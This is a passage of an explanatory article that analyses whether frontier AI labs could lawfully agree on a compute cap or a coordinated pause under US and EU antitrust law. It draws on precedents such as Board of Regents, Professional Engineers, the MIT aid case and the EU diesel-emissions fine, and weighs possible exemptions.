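The NCAA got a fuller hearing in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) for a different reason. The University of Oklahoma and the University of Georgia's athletic association had sued over the NCAA's television plan, which limited how often any college's football team could appear and in practice set what networks paid. The Supreme Court found that the plan restricted both price and output, which it would normally condemn per se. It applied the rule of reason instead because some agreements between colleges were "essential if the product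 is to be available at all". For example, teams cannot play football until they agree on the size of the field, the number of players and how much violence to allow. The NCAA still lost, seven to two, because it could not show that limiting broadcasts helped competition.

AI labs would struggle to make the same argument, because each can sell its models without its rivals' help or a shared limit on compute. The labs could reply that an AI catastrophe would leave no market to sell in. That amounts to arguing that competition is too dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected such an argument six years before *Board of Regents*.

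### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this defense a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that a court applying the rule of reason could consider whether a restriction helped or hurt competition, but not whether competition itself was good. The justices added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would come close to repealing the Act.

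This is the hardest precedent for a compute cap to overcome, because the argument for a cap is that racing is dangerous. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) acknowledges that frontier AI may be different in kind. The possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from a lab, so a court might be more lenient. But a lab's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled, and a mistake would mean years of litigation.

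*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* considers whether rules of professional ethics could avoid the problem. Courts have sometimes judged the rules of professional bodies, such as those of doctors and lawyers, under the more lenient rule of reason. To qualify, a rule would have to come from a professional body, correct a market failure, and not directly affect prices or output. A ban on building unsafe AI might meet these conditions, although the paper does not claim that courts would uphold it. A numerical cap on research fits less well because its purpose is to slow the arrival of new models, and it would bind companies rather than individual engineers.

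### Colleges that agreed on student aid

The most encouraging American precedent for the labs also comes from colleges. From the late 1950s, the eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it. Each spring they met to settle how much a family should pay if more than one of them had admitted its child. Students could then choose a college without comparing prices, and the colleges did not have to use money that could help poorer applicants to bid for the best ones.

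The Justice Department sued in 1991. The Ivy League universities promised to stop, but MIT went to trial and lost. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the Third Circuit appeals court ordered the trial judge to reconsider the case under the full rule of reason. It held that the judge should have considered MIT's argument that the agreement opened college to students who could not otherwise afford it and improved education by making classes more diverse. MIT and the government settled before a second trial, so no court decided whether these benefits outweighed the harm.

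AI labs could borrow part of MIT's argument by saying that a research cap frees computing for customers, but the rest would be harder to use. The Third Circuit gave weight to the colleges' charitable purposes, while the labs are mostly businesses competing for enormous profits. MIT could also argue that wider access gave consumers more choice, which antitrust law recognizes as a benefit. It is harder to fit avoiding a disaster that might harm everyone into that category. The Third Circuit's decision also does not bind courts in California, where the labs' subscribers sued. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court repeated that social aims unrelated to competition are a matter for Congress.

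The colleges did go to Congress, which passed a temporary exemption in 1992 and replaced it in 1994 with one known as Section 568. Colleges could agree to give aid only according to need and to use a common method of measuring need. But the exemption covered only colleges that admitted all their students without regard to ability to pay, and it did not let them agree on a particular student's award. Congress renewed it several times, then let it lapse on September 30, 2022.

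In January 2022, former students sued 16 universities that relied on Section 568, alleging that some of them had favored the children of wealthy donors and so had never qualified for the exemption. By early 2024, ten of the universities had agreed to pay a total of $284 million, without admitting wrongdoing. A similar exemption for labs would presumably come with conditions too, such as an honest count of research compute. A lab that miscounted would risk both breaking the cap and losing its antitrust protection.

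### The better the agreement, the better the evidence

Felstead compares the legal risk of several kinds of slowdown, using designs from *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models. Nobody resumes until the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

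Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organize a pause. The middle column below adapts each one to a compute cap, and the last column gives Felstead's view of its antitrust risk when used for a pause.

| Design | As a compute cap | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab chooses its own limit, as Anthropic chose its 14-day wait | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate |
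| Pausing agreement | The labs sign one contract with one another | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Legal requirement | A government sets the limit | None |

A shared auditor helps the labs' legal case because they make no promises directly to one another and the tests leave little room for discretion. But if one lab's failed test obliges its rivals to stop, the contracts still work much like an agreement among the labs. Using an intermediary has failed as a defense before. Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one at a time to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs. Some agreed only on the understanding that their rivals would too, and in 2000 a federal appeals court found an agreement among the toy makers themselves. Labs would probably want the same assurance before signing with an auditor, just as the College Sports Commission's agreement with the power conferences' colleges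 needed all 68 signatures.

A small step can turn a voluntary pause into an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that gets close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead observes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and that the two companies might then have an illegal agreement.

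A pause works if the labs commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish anyone who breaks it. Those same features help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were, a problem Felstead calls the "real quagmire". A cap strong enough to hold would come with a written limit, audit reports and a schedule of fines, all of which a court could order the labs to hand over.

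Verification adds a risk of its own, because rivals can use detailed information about one another to collude on other things. The regular compute reports that Larsen and Dean propose might let a rival work out when a new model was due. The labs could reduce this risk by giving the details only to the auditor and publishing a single percentage.

### Guidance from the agencies

The government could reassure the labs without changing the law. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20 percent of a market and for joint research that at least three independent efforts could replace. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI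 Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026).

The two agencies opened a joint public inquiry in 2026, and several commenters asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Even if they restored the old safety zones, those would not cover a useful cap, because it has to include most of the leading labs. The agencies could promise in new guidelines to judge a safety agreement under the rule of reason, but the guidelines would not bind courts, private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

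Labs could also describe a proposed cap to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can reply that it intends to sue, that it does not, or that it will not say. A favorable letter states only the department's present intention and would not stop subscribers from suing. Felstead suspects that labs have avoided asking because a refusal to answer could leave them worse off. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem. Requesting a letter would be an obvious way for labs to provide that information.

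Informal approval would protect the labs even less. In the 1930s, major oil companies bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and federal officials knew but did not stop them. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that the officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. If the labs used the meetings promised in the White House Accord to agree on a cap, they could not use Trump's signature as a defense.

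The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and it gives those companies a defense in antitrust suits. Felstead lists the act among the options that need more study. A cap under the act would need the president's support, and in September 2026 Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

### An exemption or a mandate

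Congress could protect a cap more reliably. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees that courts will judge many joint research projects under the rule of reason. Projects that notify the government also face only actual damages instead of triple damages, so the $720 million in the earlier example would fall to $240 million. As it stands, the act would not protect a cap, because it excludes agreements that restrict what members sell and most agreements that restrict their other research. Felstead would allow limits on output if they respond to a specific danger, last for a fixed time and are subject to review. This change would suit a pause after a failed test better than a standing cap, which applies whether or not anyone has found a danger.

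Another model is the 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for companies that exchange "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. Labs could use this exemption to warn one another about a dangerous capability, but it would probably not protect a cap, because an agreement to do less research is not obviously an exchange of information or assistance.

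The labs' requests have varied. In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would let the labs discuss a cap but not necessarily adopt one. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether the labs should have any exemption.

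A law that imposed the cap would avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal limit is not conspiring with its rivals. California's SB 27 would work this way, but the state would have to choose the percentage itself. If the labs agreed on a number and California only endorsed it, courts would ask whether the state was actively supervising them. The labs could ask for such a law together, since antitrust law does not forbid competitors to lobby jointly for regulation. Even the subscribers who are suing say they do not object to such lobbying.

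### The case against an exemption

Ferguson has said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). His remark adds a second worry to the charge of regulatory capture, which is that the leading labs also want permission to stop competing with each other. Critics on the left share that suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

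Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or business review letters. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that Congress might write rules that technology soon made obsolete. A third thought the major developers had already shown that they would not put safety first, and preferred direct regulation. One expert cited *Professional Engineers* to argue that agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all, because they would soon be weighing other social goals too.

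Some lawyers think the labs don't need an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This is probably right about reporting incidents and testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their public models in 2025. Felstead agrees that most such work would survive a lawsuit. But a cap would directly restrict competition between the labs, so the case for relying on existing law is much weaker there.

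A strong objection to a broad exemption is that it could also protect agreements on prices or customers that the labs presented as safety measures. To write a narrow one, Congress would have to decide what the labs could count, how low they could set the limit and when the protection ended. If Congress could agree on all that, it could require the cap instead, which would also bind developers who refused to join. The main advantage of an exemption is that it would be faster if the labs already had an agreement ready to sign.

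### Europe

The labs also sell in the European Union, whose treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, including limits on "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the agreement. The Commission did not accuse the three of fixing prices, so the case shows that it will punish companies for an agreement about research and design alone.

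European law has no exact equivalent of the per se rule, so companies can always try to justify an agreement by showing that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The labs would have to prove all four points, and they would struggle with the first, since a cap is meant to slow technical progress. Europe's exemption for joint research would not help, because it does not cover agreements to do less research.

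A Dutch case from 2013 shows how hard it can be to justify a cut in output by its benefits to society. Power companies planned to close five old coal plants as part of a national energy accord. The Dutch competition authority concluded that cleaner air would not benefit consumers enough to make up for higher electricity prices, so the companies could not agree to the closures. The government then set efficiency requirements that the old plants could not meet, and they closed.
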